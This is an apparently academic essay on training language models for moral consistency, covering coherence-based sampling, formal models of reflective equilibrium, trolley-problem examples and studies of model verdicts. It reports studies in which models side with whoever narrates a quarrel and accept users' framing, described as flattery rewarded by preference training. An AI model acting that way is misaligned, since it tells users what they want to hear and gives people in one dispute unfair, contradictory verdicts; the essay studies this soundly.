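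Training may not follow the human pattern. Text mostly preserves the arguments people chose to publish, including many by philosophers who defend pushing the man, and seldom records the small shifts that psychologists measure between one question and the next. Assistant training can also add tendencies, such as a stronger preference for inaction. The procedure matters too, because a separate majority vote on each case never puts the two cases side by side, which was the condition that helped people most.

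A simple test would be to have a base model judge the lever and the push many times in each order. In the invented trolley model, order does not affect the average verdict on the lever. A model that carried its condemnation of the push over to the next case would approve of the lever less often after judging the push. Its coherence scores would then depend on how the developer orders the cases, and putting the push first could be enough to change the verdict on the lever from approval to condemnation.

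## Whether the starting dispositions fix the moral theory reached

Three things could influence which moral theory a model reaches when it trains for coherence on only its own answers: its prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to whole patterns of verdicts; the initial set of verdicts from which a search or a round of training starts; and the order in which the verdicts come up for revision. Only the prior belongs entirely to the model. Initial verdicts are often random draws, and the developer or chance determines the order. We need to separate these influences to judge whether pressure towards coherence carries the model to whichever theory its starting dispositions already favour most.

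### A sampler that forgets its first verdicts

Qiu and colleagues, whose coherence score measures the probability of a whole set of verdicts, also describe a way to find sets that score well. It is Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique, which starts from any complete set of verdicts and repeats two steps:

1. Pick one case at random.
2. Show the model the current verdicts on all the other cases, and draw a new verdict on this one from the model's probabilities.

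The developer can favour coherent sets more strongly by raising the probabilities in step 2 to a power b and rescaling them to add up to 1. Setting b = 1 leaves them unchanged, and increasing b raises the probability of the likelier verdict.

Qiu and colleagues prove that in the long run, the share of steps that the sampler spends on a pattern π doesn't depend on where it started. The share is proportional to

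P(π)^b

where P(π) is the pattern's probability under the prior. They present this as a textbook result applied to a new setting. The proof rests on a balance between neighbouring patterns, which we can check in the invented trolley model with b = 1. Suppose the sampler is at OOO (all three acts permissible) in 20% of steps, as the prior would have it. It picks the push a third of the time and changes it to "wrong" with probability 0.18/0.38, so moves from OOO to OOW make up about 3.2% of all steps. It is at OOW in 18% of steps and moves back with probability ⅓ × 0.20/0.38, which again gives 3.2%. Every pair of neighbours balances in the same way, so the shares stay as they are.

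The prior therefore determines the long-run result, regardless of the initial verdicts. The theorem requires that the model's probability for a set of verdicts not depend on the order in which it gives them, which is only roughly true of real language models. It also requires that the sampler be able to leave any group of patterns by changing one verdict at a time.

The trolley model violates the second condition. A sampler that starts at OOO can reach WWW only through a pattern with exactly two condemnations, and all such patterns have probability zero. It will stay among OOO and the three patterns with a single condemnation forever. A sampler that starts at WWW will never leave. A developer who began with three approvals would therefore never find WWW, even though it is the most coherent pattern.

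Real language models hardly ever give a probability of exactly zero. If we replace the three zeros with 0.001 and rescale the table, the theorem applies and crossing becomes possible, but it is still rare. When the sampler is at OOW and redraws the lever, the chance of drawing "wrong" is 0.001/0.181, or about 0.6%. Getting from OOO to WWW takes about 1,120 steps on average.

With b = 1, the sampler also does little for consistency. It reproduces the model's own probabilities, so it spends more than half its time on patterns that violate the principle that the acts are alike. Raising b reduces this share, but makes the crossing much slower:

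| b | Long-run share of WWW | Long-run share of contradictory patterns | Average steps from OOO to WWW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 54% | 1,120 |
| 2 | 33% | 47% | 206,000 |
| 4 | 49% | 34% | 7 billion |

Qiu and colleagues warn about this problem, which statisticians call slow mixing. Their theorem concerns the long run, and a sampler with a high b may take very long to explore a prior with several separate peaks. They call their method tractable because each step takes little compute and because it reached coherent sets within a feasible number of rounds in their experiments, not because it is sure to find the best set quickly. In the trolley model with b = 4, a developer who started at OOO and stopped after a million steps would almost certainly never have seen WWW, so the initial verdicts would have decided the outcome.

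### A small change in the prior, or a change of order

Even a sampler that explored perfectly would be sensitive to small differences in the prior. Suppose we move 0.07 of probability from WWW to OOO in the original table, so that WWW has 0.19 and OOO has 0.27. The most coherent pattern then changes from WWW (all three acts wrong) to OOO (all three permissible), which scores −1.89 against −2.40 for WWW. Any shift above 0.03 would have the same effect. This change would be hard to notice by asking the model about one act at a time, because the probability of "permissible" rises only from 0.56 to 0.63 and the majority answer stays the same. WWW still ranks first on mutual predictability.

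The order of revision can matter just as much. With the same model and the same initial verdicts, a different first step can lead to the opposite moral view. Suppose the search starts from OWW, the verdicts of someone who accepts the lever but objects to using a person's body as a means of rescue, and always adopts the more probable verdict instead of drawing one at random. If it revises the lever first, the other two verdicts are both "wrong", so the lever becomes wrong too, which gives WWW. If it revises the trapdoor first, the lever is permissible and the push is wrong. Given those two verdicts, "permissible" is the only answer with any probability, so the pattern becomes OOW. When the search then revises the push, "permissible" is more probable than "wrong", by 0.20 to 0.18, and the result is OOO. Starting with the push also leads to OOO.

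### Formal models of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have long argued about whether people who use reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and verdicts to fit each other, would reach the same views. Until recently, descriptions of the method were too vague to settle this. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned it into a model that a computer can run. In the model, a person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. Both come from a fixed pool of sentences with known logical relations. The commitments may contradict one another indirectly, but can't include both a sentence and its negation.

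The model scores a combination of commitments C and theory T in three respects:

- **Account** is how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. It falls with each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and with each implication that the person doesn't accept.
- **Systematicity** is the simplicity of the theory. It is high when a few principles imply many sentences.
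- **Faithfulness** is how well the commitments preserve the initial ones, C₀. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The total is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C, C₀)

The person picks the theory that gives the highest Z for the current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z for that theory, and repeats both steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. Since Z never falls, the process always stops.

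Beisbart and colleagues illustrate this with seven sentences. Sentence s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and the negation of s₆. Sentence s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and the negation of s₄. They weight account at 0.35, systematicity at 0.55 and faithfulness at 0.10. Someone who starts out accepting s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅ has contradictory commitments, since s₂ rules out s₄. In the best end state, s₂ is dropped, because the single principle s₁ implies the other three commitments, while s₂ is hard to fit into any theory with them. As with mutual predictability, a claim is kept here because other claims support it.

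Someone who starts with s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆ and s₇ has no contradiction, but no single principle covers all five. The principle s₁ covers s₃, s₄ and s₅, while s₂ covers s₅, s₆ and s₇. The two resulting end states have the same score, and a random choice between tied theories determines which one the person reaches.

A small trolley example shows how the available principles can decide which verdict a person gives up. The person starts by accepting that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert the trolley, and that a bystander must not shove a man off a bridge to stop it. The only general principle in the pool requires letting five people die if saving them means killing someone else. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person ends up accepting the principle and giving up the verdict on diverting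 the trolley. The three initial verdicts didn't contradict one another, but the person gave one up for a simple theory. If the pool had also contained a principle about side effects, the person might have kept all three.

### Do different starting points converge?

Beisbart and colleagues tested how reliable the process is by running it from 500 random sets of initial commitments on the seven-sentence example. It reached a combination with the highest possible Z in 95% of the runs, and in 88% when they varied the weights at random instead. But these results don't show that different people would agree. Z includes faithfulness to the initial commitments, so two people with different starting points can each reach the highest Z possible for their own and still disagree.

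Later simulations with the same model compared pairs of random starting points. Among 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium (an optimal state in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else), the two reached the same one in 648 cases, or about 27%. Still, on 30 random sets of logical relations, a median of 870 different starting points led to only 22 different full equilibria. But for every sentence in the pool, some of these equilibria contained it and others contained its negation. So if the weights and the logic are fixed but the initial commitments can be anything, the verdict on any sentence can go either way.

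Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found even less agreement in a model where simulated people consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. When an intuition about a new case conflicts with the principle, the person can move the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the decision.

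These choices can lead two people to different principles. Suppose, to use a shorter string, that the central case is YYYN and the principle covers every case that differs from it in at most one feature. The new case NYYY differs in two, but both people feel that the principle should cover it. One could move the centre to NYYN and the other could move it to YYYY. Both changes are minimal, but the revised principles cover different cases. For example, NYNN falls under the first but not the second.

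Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who didn't communicate. When the ten started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle reduced this divergence considerably but didn't eliminate it. People diverged more when they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict was another occasion to revise. The groups converged well only when their members also shared the same strategy for conflicts, the same ranking of features, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases.

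The divergence is probably greater because the simulated people never reconsider a case once they have classified it, so early cases constrain all later revisions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made this assumption to ensure that each person would reach an equilibrium. A training method that keeps returning to old labels, as ICM's search does, might depend less on the order of cases. But their follow-up, *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium* (2024), finds that group members given identical lists of commitments arrive at the same rule only under implausible deterministic assumptions or when they can take guidance from what others have decided. Several training runs that start from one model are in a similar position, since random choices differ between runs.

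People can also agree on verdicts without agreeing on a theory. In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) adapts the model by Beisbart and colleagues to a question from Rawls's later work: when could citizens with incompatible moral doctrines all be justified in accepting the same conception of justice? Rawls assumed that every citizen's doctrine has to support the conception, not just be neutral towards it. The simulations fit this assumption, though Lohse treats them as a benchmark because they are so simplified. Two models with quite different outlooks might likewise give the same verdicts on a limited set of cases, and a test on those cases alone would wrongly suggest that they had reached the same theory.

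### A language model trained on its own revised beliefs

Betz has also applied reflective equilibrium to a language model. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) begin by asking why models contradict themselves. Their hypothesis, as summarised by Betz's research group, DebateLab@KIT, is that models pick up inconsistent views during pretraining through a discursive dilemma, in which a group's combined judgments are inconsistent although each member's judgments are consistent.

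The inconsistent triad from the trolley problem makes a good illustration. Imagine that a model learns from three kinds of writer in equal numbers and adopts the majority view on each claim:

| Writer | Diverting the trolley is permissible | Pushing the man is wrong | The two acts are morally alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | no | yes |
| Opponent of using a person's body | yes | yes | no |
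| Opponent of all killing | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

A majority of writers accepts each of the three claims, but no writer accepts all three. A model that learned the majority view on each claim would contradict itself, even though none of the writers did.

As a remedy, Betz and Richardson developed a procedure in which the model gradually revises its beliefs by training on its own output. This made the model's beliefs less incoherent, corrected its overall misplaced confidence, and eventually brought it to something like an equilibrium, with a new set of beliefs that they consider epistemically superior. But we can't tell from this which belief a model will give up. In the example, giving up any one of the three majority claims leaves the complete view of one of the writers. If 40% of the writers opposed using a person's body and the other two groups made up 30% each,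 the opponents' complete view would be the most probable. A method that selects by joint probability would then keep both trolley verdicts and reject the claim that the acts are alike. A vote on each claim would still produce the contradiction, because 70% would accept each verdict and 60% would accept that the acts are alike.

### Does the start fix the outcome?

Coherence pressure would select a theory fixed in advance only if there were a single optimum, training reached it, that optimum were a recognisable moral theory, and the method added nothing of its own.

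Once the prior, the cases and the score are fixed, there is plausibly a single optimum, because two patterns will seldom have exactly the same probability in a real model. But the example with 0.07 shows that an optimum may mean little when its lead is small. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether what a model has learned from its training text determines a unique best equilibrium, though they expect it to rule out most alternatives. A model's prior can also change with the prompt, as when naming a political party leads to a different set of coherent answers.

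Developers can also choose whether to take the prior from a base model or from one with additional training. Qiu and colleagues compared priors from three kinds of Qwen3 model: base models, chat models and models trained to reason. Under each prior, they measured the coherence of eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions, then checked whether the more coherent answers came from models that people rate more highly. This agreement between coherence and ratings improved as the model supplying the prior grew larger, most with base models and least with chat models. The ratings reflect user preferences and are only a rough proxy for truth, but the result shows that additional training changes what counts as coherent. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that developers who want to instil particular values could take the prior from a model that has them. The developer would then have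 chosen the starting dispositions for that purpose.

In practice, training may not reach the optimum. Qiu and colleagues ran their sampler with a small Llama model on 100 different sets of 100 school maths problems. With their best setting, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. But the highest accuracy within each run averaged 45.9%, and typically came at about round 20. Part of that gap is luck, since picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates accuracy. Still, they report that responses sometimes become unnatural after many rounds, and recommend stopping early if the results get worse.

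In preliminary runs, the sampler sometimes collapsed onto a narrow range of answers. To prevent this, it was set to draw each new answer with equal probability either from the model as influenced by its current answers or from the model in its initial context. This keeps the sampler close to where it began, much as faithfulness does in the model by Beisbart and colleagues. The theorem that the first answers don't matter assumes an endless run without such an anchor. If a developer anchors the sampler or stops it early, the first answers regain some influence.

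The most direct evidence for moral judgments would be a record of every verdict before and after consistency training, from several runs that differ only in their initial labels or in the order of cases. If the model's starting dispositions fix the outcome, the same verdicts should flip in every run. Alizadeh and colleagues report how many of ICM's moral labels match the crowd's, and Phan and colleagues report average changes in how a model values lives. Neither result shows which verdicts changed when two conflicted. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a record.

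An optimum also need not be a moral theory anyone would recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judgments, which express a person's moral outlook, from principles, which are candidate representations of that outlook. Several principles usually fit the same set of verdicts. WWW, for example, fits a ban on killing, a ban on interfering with runaway trolleys, and a habit of answering "wrong" whenever a trolley comes up. All three give the same verdicts in the three original cases, but only the ban on killing would allow a bystander to divert the trolley onto an empty track.

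Some equilibria are not worth calling theories. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, accepting every case and rejecting every case are both equilibria. Simulated people who respond to conflicts only by adjusting their tolerance can end up rejecting every case, even the one at the centre of their own principle. This happens when they start with a low tolerance and then meet a run of cases they feel they should reject. Language models could reach a similar equilibrium if a tendency to answer "no" has the same effect as those intuitions.

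The method's effect on the result is the easiest point to establish. From the same table, majority voting on each case leads to OOO, while selection by joint probability leads to WWW. The prior does limit joint selection, which can never pick a pattern that has zero probability under the model. Case-by-case voting can pick such a pattern, just as the majority of the three kinds of writer accepted a combination of claims that no writer held. The developer's other choices also matter, even ones that hardly look like part of the method, such as which cases to include. Suppose the developer leaves out the trapdoor case and asks only about the lever and the push. The model approves of both acts with probability 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38 and condemns both with probability 0.26, so the most coherent answer is now that both are permissible. Adding the trapdoor case back makes the answer WWW again, so the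 verdict on pushing a man to his death depends on whether the list also includes dropping him through a trapdoor, even though the model's dispositions haven't changed.

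## Whether the verdict that survives is the better one

Consistency training may keep a verdict because it was more frequent, or because the model could predict it more easily from other verdicts. Neither reason makes the verdict right, so we need another standard to tell whether training has improved a model's moral judgment. One such standard is agreement with crowd workers. ICM scores well on it, but crowds can be wrong. Researchers at Google DeepMind used several other standards to test a model whose verdicts had become much more stable.

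### A more stable model that judged no better

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet trained a small Gemma 4 model, with 8 billion parameters in total, to write better moral arguments. They hypothesized that a model that argues well will also judge well. They took their dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model picked out the conflicts and wrote the competing duties as logical formulas. A solver program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 candidates passed. The check ruled out easy compromises, but the formulas couldn't express that one duty outweighs the other.

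For each dilemma, the model argued from an assigned ethical school: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics or social contract theory. It wrote eight arguments, then compared every pair in both orders and chose the better one. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a penalty for length, so the model was learning from its own judgments of which arguments were better.

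The untrained model's preferences between arguments were fairly close to people's. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it chose the same argument in both orders about two thirds of the time, and 78.5% of those choices matched the human raters' preference.

The table compares the trained model with the untrained model, which was tested both with and without four worked examples in its prompt. The random examples came from the same kind of task as the test. The researchers chose the targeted examples to show either resistance to the narrator or the same verdict under different framings.

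| | Untrained | Trained | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options change places, hard dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| The same, easy dilemmas | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Sides with the narrator, whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

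Training more than halved the flips on hard dilemmas and made the advice much more direct. It hardly changed how often the model sided with the narrator, but the model accepted the user's framing more often. The last two rows rest on the model's own scoring, but a larger Gemma model rescored the answers from before and after training and found changes in the same directions. The larger model used a much looser standard for what counts as accepting the user's framing, and its rates were 54.3% before training and 58.6% after. In a separate test on 709 fables, the model's accuracy at picking the right moral from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

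De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them, and that the user's premise is the easiest one to build on. They haven't tested this, but the results with worked examples fit it. Four examples, whether random or targeted, made the verdicts on hard dilemmas more stable than training did, and both sets made the model accept the user's framing far more often. With random examples, the model also called 103 of the 587 easy dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 without examples. Only the targeted examples reduced its tendency to side with the narrator, and they required someone to decide in advance what a good reply looks like.

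The new stability didn't carry over when the model acted as a judge, even though it uses the same parameters for both tasks. When the model compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

Two further training runs showed the same split between stability and judgment. One used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, and the other also let the reward shape the model's private reasoning. Both kept the gain in stability, but their verdicts favored the narrator 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the main run's did.

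The reward changed the model's style more than anything else. The trained model used "must" and "should" more and "because" less, and replaced headings and numbered lists with bullet points. Most of these changes went in the same direction under all five ethical schools, and Kantian vocabulary became rarer even when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument. So training didn't commit the model to one school. But that was unlikely to happen anyway, because each comparison was between arguments from the same assigned school.

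The study's title is also somewhat broader than its evidence. A model that sides with whoever tells the story is inconsistent, because its verdict on the same quarrel changes with the narrator. Part of the finding is therefore that consistency across option orders didn't bring consistency across narrators. The fables have reference answers, but working out a fable's moral is closer to interpretation than to deciding what someone ought to do. The hard dilemmas, where flips fell most, have no agreed answers to compare the surviving verdicts with.

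The experiment used one small model and ran each version of the training once. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. A stronger model might question a user's framing where this one accepted it.

### Whether fitting together adds credibility

Philosophers had a similar dispute about reflective equilibrium long before language models. Richard Brandt objected that coherence can't make a set of moral beliefs credible unless some of them were already credible for a reason other than being believed. Without such a reason, he thought, the method only rearranges a person's prejudices. *The Evidential Weight of Considered Moral Judgments* (Cloos, 2009) discusses this as the "input objection", because it concerns what goes into the method.

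A little probability shows what is right about the objection. Suppose that the lever, the trapdoor and the push are either all permissible or all wrong, with even odds. Three judges each consider one case, and each independently gets it right with probability r. If all three agree, the probability that they are right is

r³ / [ r³ + (1 − r)³ ]

This is 77% when r is 0.6, 50% when r is 0.5 and 23% when r is 0.4. Agreement improves accuracy when verdicts are right more often than chance, makes no difference when they are right half the time, and reduces accuracy when they are usually wrong.

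The 77% also depends on the judges being independent. If there is an even chance that two of them copied the third, it drops to 64%. A language model's verdicts on the three cases come from the same parameters and training text, so they are closer to copies than to independent judgments. Consistency training weakens the evidence further, because once a developer has trained a model to give the three cases the same verdict, the agreement shows only that the training worked.

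Defenders of reflective equilibrium have several replies. One is that the method doesn't start from just any opinion. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a set of course notes, lists a filtering step in which people reduce their initial moral judgments to their considered ones before they look for principles. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes considered judgments as those made in idealised circumstances and without errors. A judge who is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain is more likely to be right, which is a reason for trust that doesn't depend on coherence. Brandt's supporters can answer that people also hold prejudices calmly. (*Reflective equilibrium is enough* defends the method from another side, arguing that it doesn't need the filter.)

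Of the training methods, copying from a clean prompt comes closest to filtering verdicts by the conditions of judgment, because it uses the verdict the model gives when no user is pressing for another. Majority voting doesn't filter by those conditions. Selecting by confidence does filter verdicts, but a model's confidence may come from how often a view appears in its training text.

A second reply, wide reflective equilibrium, adds background theories to the verdicts and principles, such as theories of what a person is or how people acquire their moral views. Daniels (2010), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, an essay first published in 1979, argues that seeing a moral theory as only verdicts and principles has helped make it nearly impossible to justify one theory over another, unless we give the verdicts a privileged status. A background theory that has support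 of its own can give us reason to prefer one of two principles that fit the verdicts equally well.

The support has to be independent, though, or the reasoning is still circular and just includes more claims. If a developer added claims from psychology or economics to the collection that ICM labels, one model would still supply all the probabilities. The added claims would provide independent support only if their labels came from evidence outside the model.

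The third reply is that every method has to start from something. Knight writes that we wouldn't need to rely on judgments if we could derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, but that no such derivation is possible. Brandt's alternative began with the desires people would still have after full exposure to facts and logic, and a critic can ask what gives those desires moral authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optimal equilibrium as one we aren't inclined to revise, because its parts together have the highest credibility "for us". None of the starting judgments needs a guarantee, because all of them remain open to revision.

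This defence works better for people than for language models. A person has to rely on their own judgment at some point, but a developer can check a model's verdicts against others' judgments. Even a few human answers can correct a coherent but mistaken picture, as they did when Mahbub and colleagues predicted opinions in three countries. The encyclopedia also presents reflective equilibrium as an account of justification rather than of truth, so defenders of reflective equilibrium can accept that a justified equilibrium may be false.

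Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, raises a doubt that would remain even if the starting verdicts were credible. He points out that philosophers have found strong reasons to doubt that true statements support one another in every domain. Optimists expect language models to rely on that support to fill gaps and correct errors. Queloz is especially concerned with questions about values. If loyalty and fairness both matter but no principle ranks them, a tidy set of verdicts might be less accurate than an untidy one.

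It is also unclear whether a base model's contradictory verdicts are a fault. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) treats belief as a state that is defective if it is false. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it predicts the text, true or not, so it may have no beliefs to which norms of coherence apply. If people write both that pushing the man is wrong and that it is permissible, a good predictor should give some probability to each. Hofweber and colleagues think that later training that rewards truthfulness can give a model beliefs. Training that rewards only agreement may not, since a model can agree with itself about falsehoods.

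### Discounting a verdict because of its cause

Knowing what caused a verdict can be a reason to trust it less. The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have argued this about the trolley problem. Greene's brain scans in 2001 suggested that cases like pushing someone in front of the trolley provoke a stronger emotional response than cases like diverting it with a lever. Singer's explanation was that people could harm one another only at close range for most of human history, so they evolved an aversion to close-range violence but no comparable aversion to killing with a lever. He argued that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing became possible a million years ago or two hundred years ago. He concluded that we should discount the aversion to pushing and keep the judgment that one death is better than five.

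The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the science contributes very little to this argument. The argument depends on the premise that bodily contact is morally irrelevant, and anyone who accepts that premise does so because of a moral intuition. Evolution presumably also shaped the concern for other people's lives that makes us want to pull the lever. Singer answers that evolution would favour concern for relatives and allies, so it doesn't easily explain the judgment that five strangers matter more than one.

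The argument is also narrower than it may seem. In a 2009 experiment by Greene and colleagues, about twice as many people approved of dropping the man through a trapdoor as of pushing him by hand. Discounting the effect of contact would justify treating the trapdoor and the push alike, but not treating either like the lever, because someone can still object to using the man's body to stop the trolley.

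We sometimes know the causes of a language model's verdicts much better than the causes of a person's, because researchers can switch them on and off. If a verdict changes when researchers swap the order of "yes" and "no", the order influenced it. Discounting that influence hardly requires a moral premise, because nobody thinks the order of two printed words affects whether a bystander may pull a lever, so Berker's objection has much less force here than against Singer.

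The preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, even if it came from assistant training. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and the training might have taught the model something true. We would have to decide whether that distinction matters morally before we could call the preference an artefact, and Berker makes the same point about bodily contact.

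Siding with the narrator is a kind of flattery, which Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, attribute to training on human preferences, because such training can reward a model for moving towards the user's beliefs. If a model clears whichever person tells the story, its verdicts on both people's accounts of the quarrel are suspect, and training it to be consistent by keeping one of them would preserve a verdict that depended on who asked.

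How much to discount a verdict depends on how much its cause varies with whether the act is actually wrong. If an artefact makes a model say "wrong" 90% of the time, whether or not the act is wrong, that answer is no evidence about the act. If the model says "wrong" for 90% of wrong acts and 60% of permissible ones, the answer is some evidence, and it raises the probability that the act is wrong to 60% if that probability was 50% beforehand.

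Discounting a verdict also doesn't show that the opposite one is right. When we correct for the invented model's lean towards "no", its probability of approving of pulling the lever rises from 0.40 to 0.56. This recovers the verdict the model would have given without the lean, but that verdict may still be wrong for other reasons. We have to make the correction before consistency training, because afterwards the model may give the distorted verdict in every wording, which would remove the differences that exposed the lean.

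### The case for reasonable inconsistency

Some contradictions may be better left alone. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that violating each one is sometimes both justified and desirable. They think consistency should be the norm, but that a model may depart from it when there are recognisable moral or contextual reasons, which it should state openly.

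Some inconsistent verdicts may be justified. A model that changes its verdict after a user corrects a fact is inconsistent over time, but repeating the old verdict would be worse. If two patients have an equal claim to a single dose of medicine, a fair lottery can favour one of them in one hospital and a patient just like the other in the next. A model may also be more confident that pushing a man off a footbridge to save others is wrong than it is of any principle that would explain why. Giving up the verdict to fit a theory could then mean giving up its best evidence. And when two considerations are closely balanced, a small difference between cases can justify different verdicts.

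Stenseke and colleagues consider recent tests of moral consistency misguided because the tests treat consistency as always good. A developer who trains a model to score well on such a test would remove the justified exceptions along with the mistakes. Stenseke and colleagues prefer tests that examine how a model reaches its verdicts, and outline a format for one. They also favour pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems serve people with different values. According to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), standard training may already reduce the range of views in a model's answers. Majority voting could reduce it further. If 56% of people approve of pulling the lever and a model answers in the same proportion, repeated voting will leave the model expressing only the majority view.

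Requiring a model to state its reasons is meant to separate justified exceptions from arbitrary ones, but a model can usually produce a reason for any verdict. A model that approves of pulling the lever and condemns pushing the man, for example, could explain that pushing him uses his body as a means. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their reward, which taught a model to argue for any assigned school in the same confident style, could also produce persuasive rationalisations of a verdict fixed in advance.

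### Consistency as fairness and predictability

The case for consistency doesn't depend on whether it leads to truth. If two people describe the same quarrel to a model and it tells each that the other is at fault, it has treated at least one of them unfairly, whatever the right answer is. Each may then be less willing to apologise. Nokhiz and colleagues argue that the major ethical schools all presuppose some form of stability. Deontology requires impartiality, consequentialism requires a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethics requires integrity of character.

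Inconsistent answers can also distort what users believe. *VAL-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models express stable values, warns that people's beliefs may come to depend on how they phrase a question instead of on the evidence. One user who asks whether an act is permissible and another who asks whether it is wrong could leave with opposite convictions, each thinking that the model had weighed the matter.

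Predictability also has practical value. An auditor who asks a question once will catch an error the model always makes, but has a 70% chance of missing one it makes in 30% of its answers. Pres and colleagues think a model that can explain its behaviour consistently could be worth having even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people could check it before relying on it for important decisions.

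However, fairness and accuracy don't always improve together. Imagine 100 quarrels, each with a right answer. The model gives the right answer 70% of the time on 60 of them and 30% of the time on the other 40, so on average it gets 54 right. If consistency training fixes each verdict at the more frequent answer, the model will get 60 right, and everyone who asks about the same quarrel will get the same answer. But people with one of the other 40 quarrels will always get the wrong answer, even if they ask again in different words. If the model were instead right 70% of the time on only 40 quarrels and 30% of the time on the other 60, training would reduce the number of right answers from 46 to 40.

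Pres and colleagues don't want models to be perfectly consistent either. They warn that training for consistency alone could make a model so cautious that it avoids contradiction by saying nothing useful, or so rigid that it ignores context. One of their remedies is to maximise a combined objective:

𝓛 + λ E[φ]

Here φ is 0 when the answers to a set of related questions are consistent and −1 when they aren't, and E averages over the answers the model might give. The term 𝓛 measures how well the model does on individual questions, for instance against known correct answers, and λ sets how much consistency counts. In arithmetic, 𝓛 can reward correct answers, but on disputed moral questions somebody has to choose which answers it rewards, and consistency doesn't determine that choice.

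The two position papers, which share Itamar Pres as an author, are closer than their titles suggest. One argues that a model may depart from consistency if it gives its reasons. The other describes a way to test whether the stated reasons are the real ones, by changing the factor the model called decisive and checking whether its verdict changes as the explanation implies.

Suppose a model approves of the lever but condemns the push because it uses the man's body to stop the trolley. It should then condemn the trapdoor too, since that also uses his body to stop the trolley. If the bystander instead knocks the man off the bridge by accident while running to a switch that diverts the trolley, the man's body plays no part in the rescue, so a model that still condemns the act for the same stated reason fails the check. Passing would show that the verdicts depend on the reason, but the reason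 could still be a bad one. For example, a model that condemned pushing only men in red coats would pass if it approved of pushing a man in a blue one.
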